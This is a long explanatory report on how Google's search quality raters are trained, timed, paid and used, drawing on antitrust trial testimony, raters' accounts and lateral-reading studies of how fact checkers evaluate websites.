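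Google gives raters no way to recognise a bought customer review other than reading many reviews closely. Its guidance is more specific for reviews on the page being rated. A review is less trustworthy if it comes from the product's manufacturer or an influencer the manufacturer pays, because of the conflict of interest. A page gets the Lowest rating if it recommends a product based on independent tests that never took place.

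Shops can fake endorsements too. In another of Google's examples, a website selling Nike Air Jordan shoes displayed the logos of the Better Business Bureau and Google Checkout but seemed to have no connection with either. Its shipping page also named another, apparently unrelated company. Google rates the page Lowest. A logo on a shop's website is only the shop's own claim, so a rater should confirm it with the organisation.

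Some websites publish AI-generated articles with made-up author profiles, sometimes including AI-generated portraits, that make readers think people wrote them. Google tells raters to give these pages the Lowest rating, and to do the same if a creator falsely claims to be a medical professional. If the profile only exaggerates someone's experience, the page gets Low.

An invented author can be hard to distinguish from an obscure one, because a search finds nothing about either. Google expects professionals to have some public reputation, so a rater can be suspicious of a supposed heart surgeon with no hospital affiliation or publications without suspecting a knitter who posts under a username. Google doesn't explain how to check a portrait or a medical licence, so raters largely have to work that out themselves.

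### The 2026 change in Europe

Google enforces its spam rules separately from raters' scores. It finds violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human review, which can lead to a penalty called a manual action. A penalised site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google introduced its policy on site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it in Europe in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) describes a less severe method, in which its systems can treat part of a website as a separate site, so that part gains nothing from the main site's reputation.

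Publishers complained about the penalties. In November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of large technology companies, as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels opens probe into Google 'demoting' some publishers in search results* (2025). The Commission had found signs that Google was demoting news publishers whose websites carried content from commercial partners. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its global annual turnover, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

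On 28 August 2026, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August these manual actions would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The penalties still apply to searches elsewhere. For searchers in the EEA, Google may instead separate the affected section so that, over time, it ranks independently of the rest of the website. Eligible sites that dispute a decision can go to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

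Separation is milder than a penalty. Google normally presumes that a page is as good as the rest of its website, according to the policy text that Search Engine Roundtable quotes. It drops that presumption for a separated section, so a newspaper's casino pages would compete with other casino pages on their own merits. Google doesn't separate every such section automatically, and a separated section doesn't lose the main site's advantages immediately.

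The Commission's spokesman told Reuters that the old policy "unfairly penalised publishers". A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that European users were "no less frustrated" than others by such tactics. Both complaints are plausible, because a rule that depends on a publisher's motives will probably affect some honest partnerships as well as deceptive ones. Raters face the same problem when they assess a sponsored article.

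Google's announcement does not mention raters, and the September 2025 guidelines still tell them to rate site reputation abuse Lowest. Google also tells them to ignore a page or website's country when rating its quality. A rater in Germany should therefore presumably still rate the supplement article Lowest, even though a manual action would no longer lower its ranking for German searchers. Google rewrote parts of the Low and Lowest sections in January 2025 to match its spam policies more closely, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, so a later edition may reflect the European change.

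## How Google trains, tests and uses its raters

The guidelines describe how a careful rater works. Google has said much less publicly about how it makes sure that raters work this way. The best evidence comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, in which the court agreed with the Justice Department and several states that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements.

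Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search quality, testified on 18 October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records the questioning by Google's lawyer. The same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for that afternoon records the government's cross-examination.

Nayak testified for Google, which wanted to show that its results were good because of its engineering and not just because it collected more clicks than its rivals. He therefore had a reason to stress the raters' importance. His admissions about the weaknesses of ratings deserve more weight, because they didn't help Google's case.

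### The test on the guidelines

Nayak said Google expects raters to "read this document, understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it". They then apply the guidelines to the queries and results Google gives them. He called the guidelines "our product spec", meaning a description of what Google wants its search engine to be.

He did not describe the questions, the pass mark or the failure rate. He also did not say whether raters retake the test when Google revises the guidelines. This could matter because Google first defined site reputation abuse in the January 2025 edition, as Rijo notes, so anyone who qualified before then took a test on rules that lacked the definition. Some raters have given their own accounts of the tests.

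A test on the guidelines can show that someone knows they should believe independent sources over a website's own claims, but not whether they will still look for those sources at the end of a long shift.

Google learns from raters' work after they qualify. In a blog post about its October 2021 revision of the guidelines and earlier ones, Google said that it sometimes finds concepts "especially challenging for raters" and changes the guidelines to improve the ratings. In 2020, for example, it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia page would be useful for a query. Google must find such problems by comparing ratings with each other or with some other standard, but it does not describe its method in the post. It presents the 2021 changes to reputation research mainly as an effort to clarify the language, so they are not evidence that raters had been getting the research wrong.

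### The information satisfaction score

Google's most important measure of search quality is the information satisfaction score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. Google calculates it from raters' judgements in stages:

1. Google takes a sample of queries that represents what people search for.
2. Raters judge each result for each query.
3. Google combines the ratings of a query's results into a score for that query.
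4. It combines the scores for all the queries into one score for the sample.

To illustrate the size of a point, Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from Google's results would lower the score by about half a point. Google also has raters score Bing's results for the same queries, and he put Google's lead at three to four points, or six to eight times the estimated effect of removing Wikipedia.

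Nayak said the score reflects both the relevance of results and the reliability of their sources, but he did not say how much reliability counts. His testimony therefore does not show how much a better-researched Page Quality rating would change the score. Google also tracks reliability separately with a page quality measure, and a December 2020 presentation set 2021 goals for both the score and this measure.

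A rough calculation suggests that a single dangerous result would barely affect the score. In a sample of 15,000 queries, the size Nayak used as an example, if every query counted equally and the score for one fell from 80 to 0, the overall score would fall by 80 ÷ 15,000, or about 0.005 points. It would take about 94 such failures to lower the score as much as losing Wikipedia would. Google's actual weights may be different, but one result will have little effect on any average over thousands of queries. A fraudulent shop could therefore rank first for a handful of searches without visibly lowering the score.

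Google has tested whether the score reflects what users want. People used Google more when experiments raised the score and less when experiments lowered it, though they did not know anything had changed. The size of the effect is redacted in the court record. Google's analysts found a straight-line relationship between the score and usage over the range they tested, but warned that it might not hold for larger changes.

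These experiments are good evidence that the score measures something people value, but weaker evidence that it measures reliability, because people who believe a false page may be satisfied with it and come back the next day.

### Quality tests and side-by-side experiments

The latest yearly totals available are for 2023. Besides its roughly 719,000 search quality tests and 125,000 side-by-side experiments, Google ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic that year and launched 4,781 changes, according to Rijo. That is about 150 quality tests and 26 side-by-side experiments for every launch.

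Google reuses old ratings across its hundreds of thousands of quality tests, so raters don't carry out a new study for each one. Nayak explained this to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia when the government's lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, asked about an earlier total. Google keeps the ratings that raters have given to the results for a set of queries. When an engineer tries a new way of ranking, most of the same pages usually come up again, perhaps in a different order, and Google sends raters only the results that have no rating yet. Many tests need few new ratings or none, so engineers can run them quickly and with little or no approval.

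Reusing ratings is efficient, but the reputation research behind them could be out of date. If a rater researched a shop's reputation in March and found nothing wrong, and newspapers exposed the shop as a fraud in June, an engineer who reused the rating in July would be using one that missed the fraud. A rating from someone who did no research could also affect many tests. Nayak did not say how long Google keeps a rating before asking for a new one.

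Side-by-side experiments are slower because people must score every comparison afresh, so Google runs fewer of them. It used this method in 2017 to test a change it was considering to Navboost, a system that records which results people clicked for past queries. The change would cut the click history Navboost used from 18 months to 13. Google also tested it in other ways, including on live traffic, and found no meaningful loss of quality.

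Google can use the same method to find its own weaknesses. In April 2020, Nayak told colleagues that Google did very well overall in a side-by-side comparison with Bing on COVID-19 queries, and that his team was examining the queries where Google had lost.

Good ratings do not guarantee that Google will launch a change. Google also considers live traffic, how quickly results load, how much computing capacity the change needs and how complicated it would make the system.

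### Why Google uses raters as well as clicks

Google pays thousands of people for their opinions even though it can see what people click on across billions of searches. Nayak gave clickbait as the reason. People click on a sensational headline because they want to know what is behind it, even if the page turns out to be poor, so a search engine that relied only on clicks would promote such pages.

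He said page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks" and that when Google slightly improves page quality, its live experiments tend to get slightly worse results. He made a similar point in a later call, recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). According to the notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor measure of whether users have been well served.

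This is a strong argument for using raters, but only if they look beyond the page itself. A rater who gives a shop a high score because it looks professional makes much the same mistake as a customer who clicks on it for that reason. Searching for what others say about the shop is one of the main ways raters can improve on click data.

### Ratings as training data

Google usually denies only that ratings affect ranking directly. The court record shows which ranking systems it trains on them, and how.

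Three of these systems use machine learning, meaning they learn patterns from examples. Nayak said that all three learn from search logs, which record queries and clicks, and from raters' scores. He described the order for two of them, which Google trains on clicks and queries first and then fine-tunes on ratings. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

| Ranking system | What it does | How Google uses ratings |
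|---|---|---|
| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results | Fine-tunes the model on them |
| DeepRank | Uses an understanding of language to judge how well a page matches a query | Trains the model on them along with search logs |
| RankEmbed BERT | Finds extra pages that are close in meaning to the query | Fine-tunes the model on them |

Nayak said Google could not train RankBrain on ratings alone. Clicks supply most of the data, and raters help correct what the model learns from that data.

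Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), one of which was adapted from a Google slide, also list rating data in the training of two other ranking components, QBST and Term Weighting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) suggests that the practice is widespread. According to the notes, engineers develop most signals by fitting a mathematical curve to data such as page content, clicks and "label data from human raters". A signal is a measurement used in ranking, such as how closely the words on a page match a query.

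No single rating changes a page's ranking, but a model trained on many ratings applies what it learned to pages no rater has seen, so raters' habits can have a wide effect. If raters tend to overrate polished websites, the model may learn to do the same. Google would then evaluate the model using more ratings from people with the same habit, so the model could score well by repeating their mistake.

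How much this matters for reputation research depends on which ratings Google uses. Nayak called the training data "IS scores" and described these models' task mostly as judging whether a page is relevant to a query. Kim said that Google's separate page quality score is "incredibly important" and depends largely on the website rather than the query. That resembles what raters investigate when they research a website's reputation, but it is unclear from the notes whether Google builds this score from raters' Page Quality ratings.

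The role of ratings in AI Overviews is also unclear. In its September opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google uses "Search data" to train a model that helps write the overviews. The plaintiffs never explained what kind of search data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. The data might include ratings, clicks or both.

The court ordered Google to share some of its click and query data, including the data behind RankEmbed, with qualified competitors, but it did not order Google to share raters' scores. The plaintiffs had conceded that Google could keep the scores, and the judge, Amit Mehta, described them as proprietary data. Competitors therefore can't use this remedy to check how consistent or accurate the ratings are.

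### Weaknesses that Google acknowledged

Nayak accepted that raters have to guess what a searcher wants. They see only the query and perhaps a location. Clicks have the advantage of coming from the people who wanted the information.

Raters may also know too little about the subject. Dintzer gave the example of someone looking up how to hang a 500-pound picture. An experienced person could tell whether the instructions were any good, but a rater might not. Nayak agreed and said raters are supposed to represent typical users, most of whom have never hung such a picture either.

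This defence is reasonable for judging whether instructions are easy to follow, but it works less well for judging whether to trust them, because a typical user may be easy to fool. Representing ordinary users helps raters judge what people want, but to judge reliability they have to do something most users don't, such as checking who wrote the instructions.

Raters' limited time is another weakness. A presentation from a 2019 event for Google's search quality staff contrasted users, who may have years of experience with a topic, with raters, who "have only a few minutes to grasp the topic". Nayak agreed that the two groups judge results in different contexts. The slide doesn't give a time limit for tasks, but if a few minutes is typical, raters have little time to find a website's homepage, try several searches and read enough reviews to tell whether a business is fraudulent or just has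 a few unhappy customers.

An internal newsletter about ranking described DeepRank as able to learn the understanding of language and the common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance". Guesses based on common sense may be adequate for judging whether a page is relevant to a question, but they are much less useful for judging whether a charity is honest.

The 2019 presentation also warned that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users." When Dintzer asked whether a system with a high information satisfaction score might not be better for actual users, Nayak said, "It might not." He then pointed to the experiments linking higher scores to greater use of Google. He held that the score works well on average but can be wrong for particular people, which is plausible.

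Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, testified that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile results. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that this understated Bing's quality, and cited a Google document from August 2020 that called the two search engines comparable on desktop computers. Fox did not know what raters would have found on desktop. This casts some doubt on Google's measured lead over Bing, but it has little to do with how well raters investigate sources.

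Dintzer did not ask about reputation research. The admissions concern what raters know and how much time they have, not how often they do the searches that the guidelines require.

### What Google has not disclosed

Nayak's testimony and Google's public statements explain the general system fairly well, but they leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the quality of the raters' work. For instance, neither Nayak nor Google's blog post mentions known-answer tasks, which have an already settled correct rating and which an employer can use to test raters.

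| Subject | What Google has said | Not found in the testimony, trial exhibits or Google's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Raters read the guidelines and take a test on them | The questions, the pass mark, the failure rate and whether the test includes a live reputation search |
| Information satisfaction score | It pools ratings into a score from 0 to 100 | How much each rating counts, and how much depends on reliability |
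| Agreement between raters | Some concepts are especially hard for raters | How often two raters give the same page the same rating |
| Known-answer tasks | Nothing | Whether Google uses them, and what happens to raters who fail |
| Time per task | Raters have "only a few minutes" to understand a topic | The time allowed for each kind of task, and how much of it is for reputation research |
| Repeat ratings | Google reuses old ratings and requests new ones for unrated results | How many people rate each result, and how Google settles disagreements |
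| Searches by raters | The guidelines suggest queries to try | Whether Google records the queries raters run or the pages they open |
| Training data | Several ranking systems learn from ratings | How many ratings they use, and whether AI Overviews depend on them |

Google may well do many of these things without disclosing them. It depends on ratings from about 16,000 people, so it has good reason to check their work, and the court kept many details of its systems confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, because a known-answer task stops working once raters can recognise it. But publishing an overall agreement rate wouldn't reveal those tasks, and researchers outside Google have published agreement figures for similar work.

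The system may also have changed since the trial. Nayak agreed in 2023 that the information satisfaction score was always a human measure. In 2026, Google advertised for an engineer to build AI-based raters, so humans may no longer do all of its evaluations.

### Why a rating cannot show that the rater searched

A rating doesn't always show whether the rater did any research, because raters can often reach the same one without it. A rater who recognises the Cleveland Clinic's name and chooses Highest gives the same rating as one who spends ten minutes reading what doctors think of it. For the village running club, a rater who searches and finds nothing may choose the same rating as one who never searches.

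Suppose a rater judges 100 pages only by how they look. A proper search would confirm the first impression for 95 of them, but the other five are frauds that look respectable, like the shop selling jungle gyms. A rater who judges appearances well will get 95 ratings right without doing any of the required research. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably be pleased, even though users could lose money on the five pages the rater got wrong.

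Comparing raters with each other has a similar weakness. If two raters skip the search and like the jungle gym shop's photographs, they will agree. A third rater who finds the customers' complaints and chooses Lowest will then look unreliable. High agreement is good evidence that raters apply the scale in the same way, but it doesn't show that they looked at outside evidence.

A wrong rating doesn't prove that the rater skipped the search. The rater might have searched and found only the shop's paid publicity, or found the complaints and decided they were fake. These raters would need different help from someone who hadn't searched, but the score doesn't show what went wrong.

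The comment box in a Page Quality task could provide better evidence that a rater did the research. A rater who describes what a newspaper reported about fraud at the shop has probably read the report, while one who writes only that the shop "has a good reputation" may not have looked anything up. Nayak did not say whether anyone reads these comments or checks the sources in them.

A record of the rater's searches would be more direct. It would show which queries the rater tried and which results they opened, though not how carefully they read them. Google could probably collect these records more easily than most employers, since raters do the research on its own search engine.

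## What raters say about doing the work

A few raters have publicly described some of what Google has left out about the job, such as how vendors check ratings and how strictly they limit time. The raters describe hard exams and having only a few minutes for each result. They say very little about whether they look up a website's reputation.

### Who has described the job

The most detailed account is Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater*, from 2012. The anonymous rater, who worked for the vendor Lionbridge, wanted to correct what others had written about the programme. The interviewer never met him but asked for screenshots of the rating website as evidence that he worked there.

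Cyrus Shepard, whose main job is helping businesses rank higher in Google, applied to see whether a vendor would hire him. His *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* describes the tests and the training. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, spoke to NPR (2023) and appeared in a radio report by Kerr (2023). Raters had protested at Google's headquarters over pay a month earlier, according to OnLabor (2024).

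The largest study is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. It covers many kinds of American data workers, so its percentages may not hold for search raters.

| Account | People | How they came to speak | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Land | 1 | Contacted the publication | 2011–2012 |
| NPR | Stackhouse | Spoke to a reporter | 2023 |
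| Shepard | 1 | Wrote about his own job | Until Appen lost its contract in 2024 |
| Fortune | 1 | Wrote about their own job | 2024 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 surveyed, 15 interviewed | Chose to take part | 2025 |

None of these people came from a random sample of raters. Unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter or answer a union's survey, although the Lionbridge rater liked the job and said it had improved his opinion of Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report that drew on ten more workers, but they rated Google's AI products, which is a different job.

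Raters sign strict confidentiality agreements. Shepard said his allowed him to discuss only common knowledge in his industry and what came from his own skills and experience. A rater may not mention reputation research because the agreement forbids describing tasks in detail.

### The entrance exam

Lionbridge gave one applicant six days to complete a two-part exam. The first part had 24 essay questions about applying the guidelines to situations they did not cover, such as a site that showed no signs of spam but still felt spammy. The applicant, who had taken graduate-level literature courses, called it the hardest test of his life.

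The second part had 143 search results to rate. He needed at least 90% in each of four categories, which came from an older version of Google's usefulness scale. One question paired the query "crispy cream" with a website that sold guitars of that name. The correct rating was Useful, because the searcher might have wanted the guitars. If the searcher had typed "Krispy Kreme", the doughnut brand, the same page would have been off-topic.

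That question tests whether a candidate visits the page and thinks about the searcher. The rater does not mention any question that tests whether the candidate would find out if the guitar shop was honest.

The second part consisted of known-answer tasks, for which Lionbridge had already decided the correct ratings. Google's witness at the antitrust trial did not mention such tasks, but at least one vendor was using them to select raters in 2011. The interview does not cover whether Lionbridge also hid such tasks among raters' ordinary work, where they would test habits as well as knowledge.

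Shepard first took the tests without studying and failed, despite his professional knowledge of Google's search results. He then needed about two weeks to study and pass, using practice tests and other material in addition to the guidelines. He says many applicants never pass. His experience supports Google's claim, which Rijo also reports, that raters have to learn the guidelines thoroughly.

Two anonymous Glassdoor reviews of TELUS, another company that hires search evaluators, are less consistent. One applicant (2023) failed a test that lasted several hours and required a Needs Met rating, a Page Quality rating and a comment explaining them. An employee who applied in August 2025 described "simple online quizzes". Neither reviewer named the client, so the second may have applied for different work.

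### Feedback and pressure to agree

New raters at Lionbridge attended a weekly two-hour webinar and completed training modules. For the first four weeks, the rater had to comment on every rating he gave, and someone reviewed his comments and replied. Such feedback could teach reputation research well, because a reviewer could ask for the source of a claim that a shop had a good reputation. The rater did not say whether reviewers asked such questions.

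Lionbridge then checked his ratings against other people's. He guessed from the comments he saw that about six raters judged each task. If they disagreed, Lionbridge returned the task and they had to debate it. If they still could not agree, a moderator, usually a promoted rater, read the comments and chose a rating. This happened to him only once, because the others usually accepted a rating after someone explained the reasons for it.

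A debate like this could make reputation research more effective, because if only one rater had found a news report of fraud, that rater could share it and persuade the others.

But Lionbridge also counted returned tasks when it judged raters' quality. The rater said his rating "has to be similar to what other raters have said". A rater who expected the others to judge a shop by its appearance could avoid a returned task by doing the same, even if the evidence supported a different rating.

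He described Lionbridge's training as "very intense", and Shepard also praised his own training. But in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These accounts could both be true, since the survey covered other jobs too, and a rater who knows the guidelines well may still struggle with an experimental task that has its own instructions.

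### Minutes per task

The rater who wrote in Fortune worked with a timer and had a few minutes to label each search result, "less time than it takes to do the job right". In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who were given an average estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Google tells raters to spend a few minutes on a page's main content alone, so a limit that short would leave almost no time for reputation research. But the Fortune rater did not say which type of task had this limit. Lionbridge set a separate time for each type, so Page Quality tasks may have allowed longer.

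In the section of the guidelines on harmfully misleading information, Google twice tells raters to research claims "to the extent the task time allows". It makes no such exception for reputation research, which it requires in every Page Quality task. Under these rules, a rater who runs out of time can leave a medical claim unchecked but must still research the publisher's reputation. In practice, both kinds of research probably have to fit within the same few minutes.

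Google lets raters release tasks they cannot judge, but it does not include lack of time among its examples of good reasons. It also warns raters that it may ask for more details, depending on the number and type of tasks they release.

Lionbridge set productivity goals for each type of task, and a rater who missed them went on probation and could not work. A rater who spent ten minutes reading customers' complaints about a shop might have produced a better rating but lost income for working too slowly.

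Lionbridge worked out how long tasks should take by giving raters "Time to Rate" tasks, which measured speed but not accuracy. If most raters skipped reputation research during these tasks, the resulting limit would be too short for anyone who did it properly. The rater did not say whether this happened.

Google says the work gets faster with practice. This is probably true of finding a homepage or choosing a rating, but it is less true of reputation research, because each unfamiliar shop needs a new search and reading the reviews takes about as long each time.

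A hurried rater can also try one query, skim the results and report finding nothing. Google does not count a lack of reputation information against a small website.

### Pay and unpaid waiting

Raters' hourly pay has barely changed since 2011. The Lionbridge rater earned $14.50 an hour, and Appen's raters made $14 to $14.50 in 2023, according to NPR. According to a correction to Kerr's report, a raise had not yet taken effect. Stackhouse said that raters supported billions of dollars of Google's revenue and "get paid less than your average fast food worker". Workers in the union's survey reported a median of $15.

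Vendors also limited raters' hours. Lionbridge required at least 10 hours a week and allowed no more than 20. According to OnLabor, Appen's cap kept raters from qualifying for the $15 minimum that Google set at the time for contract workers.

In the union's survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earned the median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would average about $11.75 an hour.

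Time limits threaten reputation research more directly than low pay does. Low pay does not in itself give raters a reason to skip research. A rater who earns an hourly wage and has no other tasks waiting does better to use all the time allowed, because finishing early may only mean more unpaid waiting. Low pay could still do harm by driving away experienced raters, though none of these accounts measures how many leave.

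Google has said it is not the raters' joint employer, yet it depends heavily on their work. Sullivan called feedback from everyday users, which raters supply, "a key part of our evaluation process". Google writes the guidelines that require reputation research, while vendors such as Lionbridge have enforced the time limits, so each can leave it to the other to ensure raters have enough time for it.

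Google's $83 million contract with Appen ended in March 2024. Shepard lost his job as a result and wrote that, to his knowledge, no raters were left in North America. But the Fortune rater described still working daily in Oklahoma that May, and the union's 2025 report quotes a search quality rater named Kirn Gill II. Shepard was probably generalising from what happened at Appen, which is a risk with any single rater's account.

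### What academic research adds

Academic research helps explain why raters' working conditions are hard to study. Bilić, a researcher in Zagreb, summarised his paper *Search algorithms, hidden labour and information control* (2016) in a blog post for the London School of Economics. He divided the labour behind Google's search engine into three kinds: the paid work of its engineers, the unpaid contribution of users whose searches supply data, and the work of raters hired through other companies. He considered the raters' work the least transparent.

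According to company reports cited by Bilić, Google accounted for 11% of Lionbridge's $560 million revenue in 2015, or about $62 million, though some of that may have paid for services other than rating. Google did not fully disclose the details of the arrangement. Bilić argued that Google needed raters because people in different places interpret the same results differently, and these differences are hard to capture in a mathematical formula.

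He also described the workers who test and adapt search engines for local markets as "low-skilled". The union's report calls data work skilled and says companies should treat it that way. For reputation research, the union has the better argument. Google asks for no formal expertise, but a rater has to recognise paid publicity and fake reviews and decide which outside sources to trust. People can learn this without a degree, but it takes training and time.

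*A Critique of the Political Economy of Algorithms* similarly relies on documents, including Google's annual filings from 2004 to 2016 and the guidelines from 2016 and 2017. Such documents can show how Google organises the work and what it asks of raters, but not what raters do when they evaluate a page under timed conditions.

### Whether raters do the searches

The Lionbridge rater came closest to describing how he judged a website. He first looked for signs of spam, such as hidden text and links that secretly sent visitors elsewhere. Once satisfied that the site was good, he considered whether the page would help someone who had typed the query. Both steps involved vertical reading, or studying the page itself.

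The rater did search elsewhere when he could not understand a query, such as "release liner", which he learned was a material used in cutting vinyl for signs. For a query about Nike running shoes, he said, "With a recognized brand name like that, it wasn't hard to determine quality." Recognising a name is quick and often reliable, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar shop, where reputation research matters most.

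This does not show that he broke any rules. He was mostly describing tasks in which raters judged how well a result matched a query, under much older guidelines, and the interviewer did not ask whether he researched websites' reputations. He said that raters considered whether news came from a trustworthy source, but he did not say how they decided.

The later accounts contain even less information. Shepard notes that the guidelines have extensive instructions for researching a website and its author, but he does not say how often he followed them. One of Stackhouse's tasks was to mark whether YouTube results were upsetting, offensive or pornographic, which he could do without knowing who had made the videos.

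These accounts are good evidence that raters feel rushed. The complaint appears in both the Fortune article and the union's survey, and the Lionbridge rater, who liked the job, also described strict time limits. But the accounts cannot show how many of Google's roughly 16,000 raters skip the research, or how often. A larger survey might not show this either, because raters have a reason not to admit skipping a required step.

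The accounts also do not show how much skipping reputation research changes the ratings. That depends on how often raters see pages that look much better than their reputations, and on whether a few minutes of searching would reveal the difference.

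## Experiments on searching outside the page

Researchers have tested whether people judge web pages better when they look for outside evidence, and whether people can learn to look for it. They studied students, historians, fact checkers, paid online workers and members of the public, so their results apply only indirectly to Google's raters. The results were most encouraging when people searched to find out who was behind a website. People who searched to check a false news story sometimes became more likely to believe it.

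### Fact checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 45 people as they evaluated live websites: 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants could click on links, open new tabs and search as they normally would, and they thought aloud as they worked. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes and included six tasks, three of which the paper describes.

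In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians, has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of students as especially likely to be bullied.

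All ten fact checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians could not decide between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. Many trusted its name, official-looking logo and ".org" address. One student thought ".org" meant a government agency might have subsidised the site, and another liked the bullet points and the lack of banner advertisements. Seven historians commented on the article's references, most of which were to academic journals. Any organisation can give its website these features.

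The second website, minimumwage.com, argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and make jobs scarcer. Its "About" page said it was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute, but neither website said so. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not found the institute that someone else was paying for the site, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Four-fifths of the students needed this prompt, including one who had spent two minutes on an interactive map of state minimum wages.

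All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm. One read the institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful" and opened a new tab to search for the institute's name. In a little over two minutes she had found an account by a reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no evidence of an office there.

The third task was to find out who paid the legal costs of nine California students who sued over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The Stanford students found his name fastest, but many relied on partisan or otherwise questionable websites. The fact checkers were slower because they chose their sources more carefully and confirmed the answer elsewhere.

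| Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's website (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score on minimumwage.com before the prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| People who traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time they took to trace it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
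| Score on the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find the lawsuit's funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The times for leaving the College's page leave out the two historians and nine students who never left it.

The differences are large, but the study was small and used only a few websites. The scores for the two website evaluations also depend mainly on knowing who is behind a site, which is what lateral reading reveals, so they do not show who would best judge whether the College's advice on bullying was sound. Fact checkers also knew more about online sources to begin with, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of their method from that of their experience. However, two of the historians left the sites slightly faster than the average fact checker and also evaluated the sites well, which suggests that the method matters.

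The times help show what raters can do in the few minutes that some of them describe. One fact checker assessed the College in under two minutes. Fact checkers needed almost three and a half minutes on average to expose minimumwage.com, and the historians who managed it needed six. A hurried rater could probably assess the College but might run out of time on minimumwage.com.

### Comparison with Google's instructions

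Google's raters and the fact checkers both leave a website to see what others say about it, and both use Wikipedia and news reports. They also treat the website's "About" page similarly. Several fact checkers opened it almost immediately, but they used it to find a name to search for and did not simply trust its claims.

Google gives raters suggested queries, while the fact checkers had to think of their own. The suggestions would have helped one historian, who investigated minimumwage.com by searching for [minimum wage.com] and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding the word "conservative?" didn't help, so she went back to reading the site. Google's query ["minimumwage.com" -site:minimumwage.com] would at least have removed the site's own pages.

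Fixed queries probably help weak searchers most, but they only start a search. The query above would not exclude the institute's website, and a rater who stopped there might conclude that a respectable research group ran the site. The fact checkers visited six sites on average before reaching their conclusions. Each time they found a new name, they had to decide whether to investigate it too.

The fact checkers were also careful about which results they opened. In the lawsuit task, one spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page before clicking on anything. She skipped websites from the two sides in the case and opened Wikipedia and three news articles. Wineburg and McGrew call this "click restraint". Google's rules for reputation research give more guidance on what to type and which sources to believe than on how to choose among results. Raters could easily learn this habit, and it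 would make them rely less on Google's ranking.

The biggest difference is that raters must examine the main content. Wineburg and McGrew consider close reading "a colossal waste of time" when the reader doesn't yet know whether to trust the source. Raters can't skip it, but they could search first. Doing so helped the fact checker who investigated the College understand its article. He left the page after eight seconds and read about the organisation on Wikipedia. When he returned, he recognised the phrase "no group should be singled out" as a possible reference to gay students, among others. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

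It is unclear whether Google's rule and the research on lateral reading influenced each other. Google's May 2019 edition, which already required reputation research, appeared 20 months after Wineburg and McGrew released their working paper and 10 months after the date of their later version. But Google had been publishing full editions since 2015, so its rule could be older than the study. The working paper does not include the guidelines in its references.

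### Teaching people to search

Several American studies have tested whether students can learn the fact checkers' methods. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared sections of a first-year civics course that included added lessons with sections that the same instructors taught as usual. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested recorded lessons in an online nutrition course.

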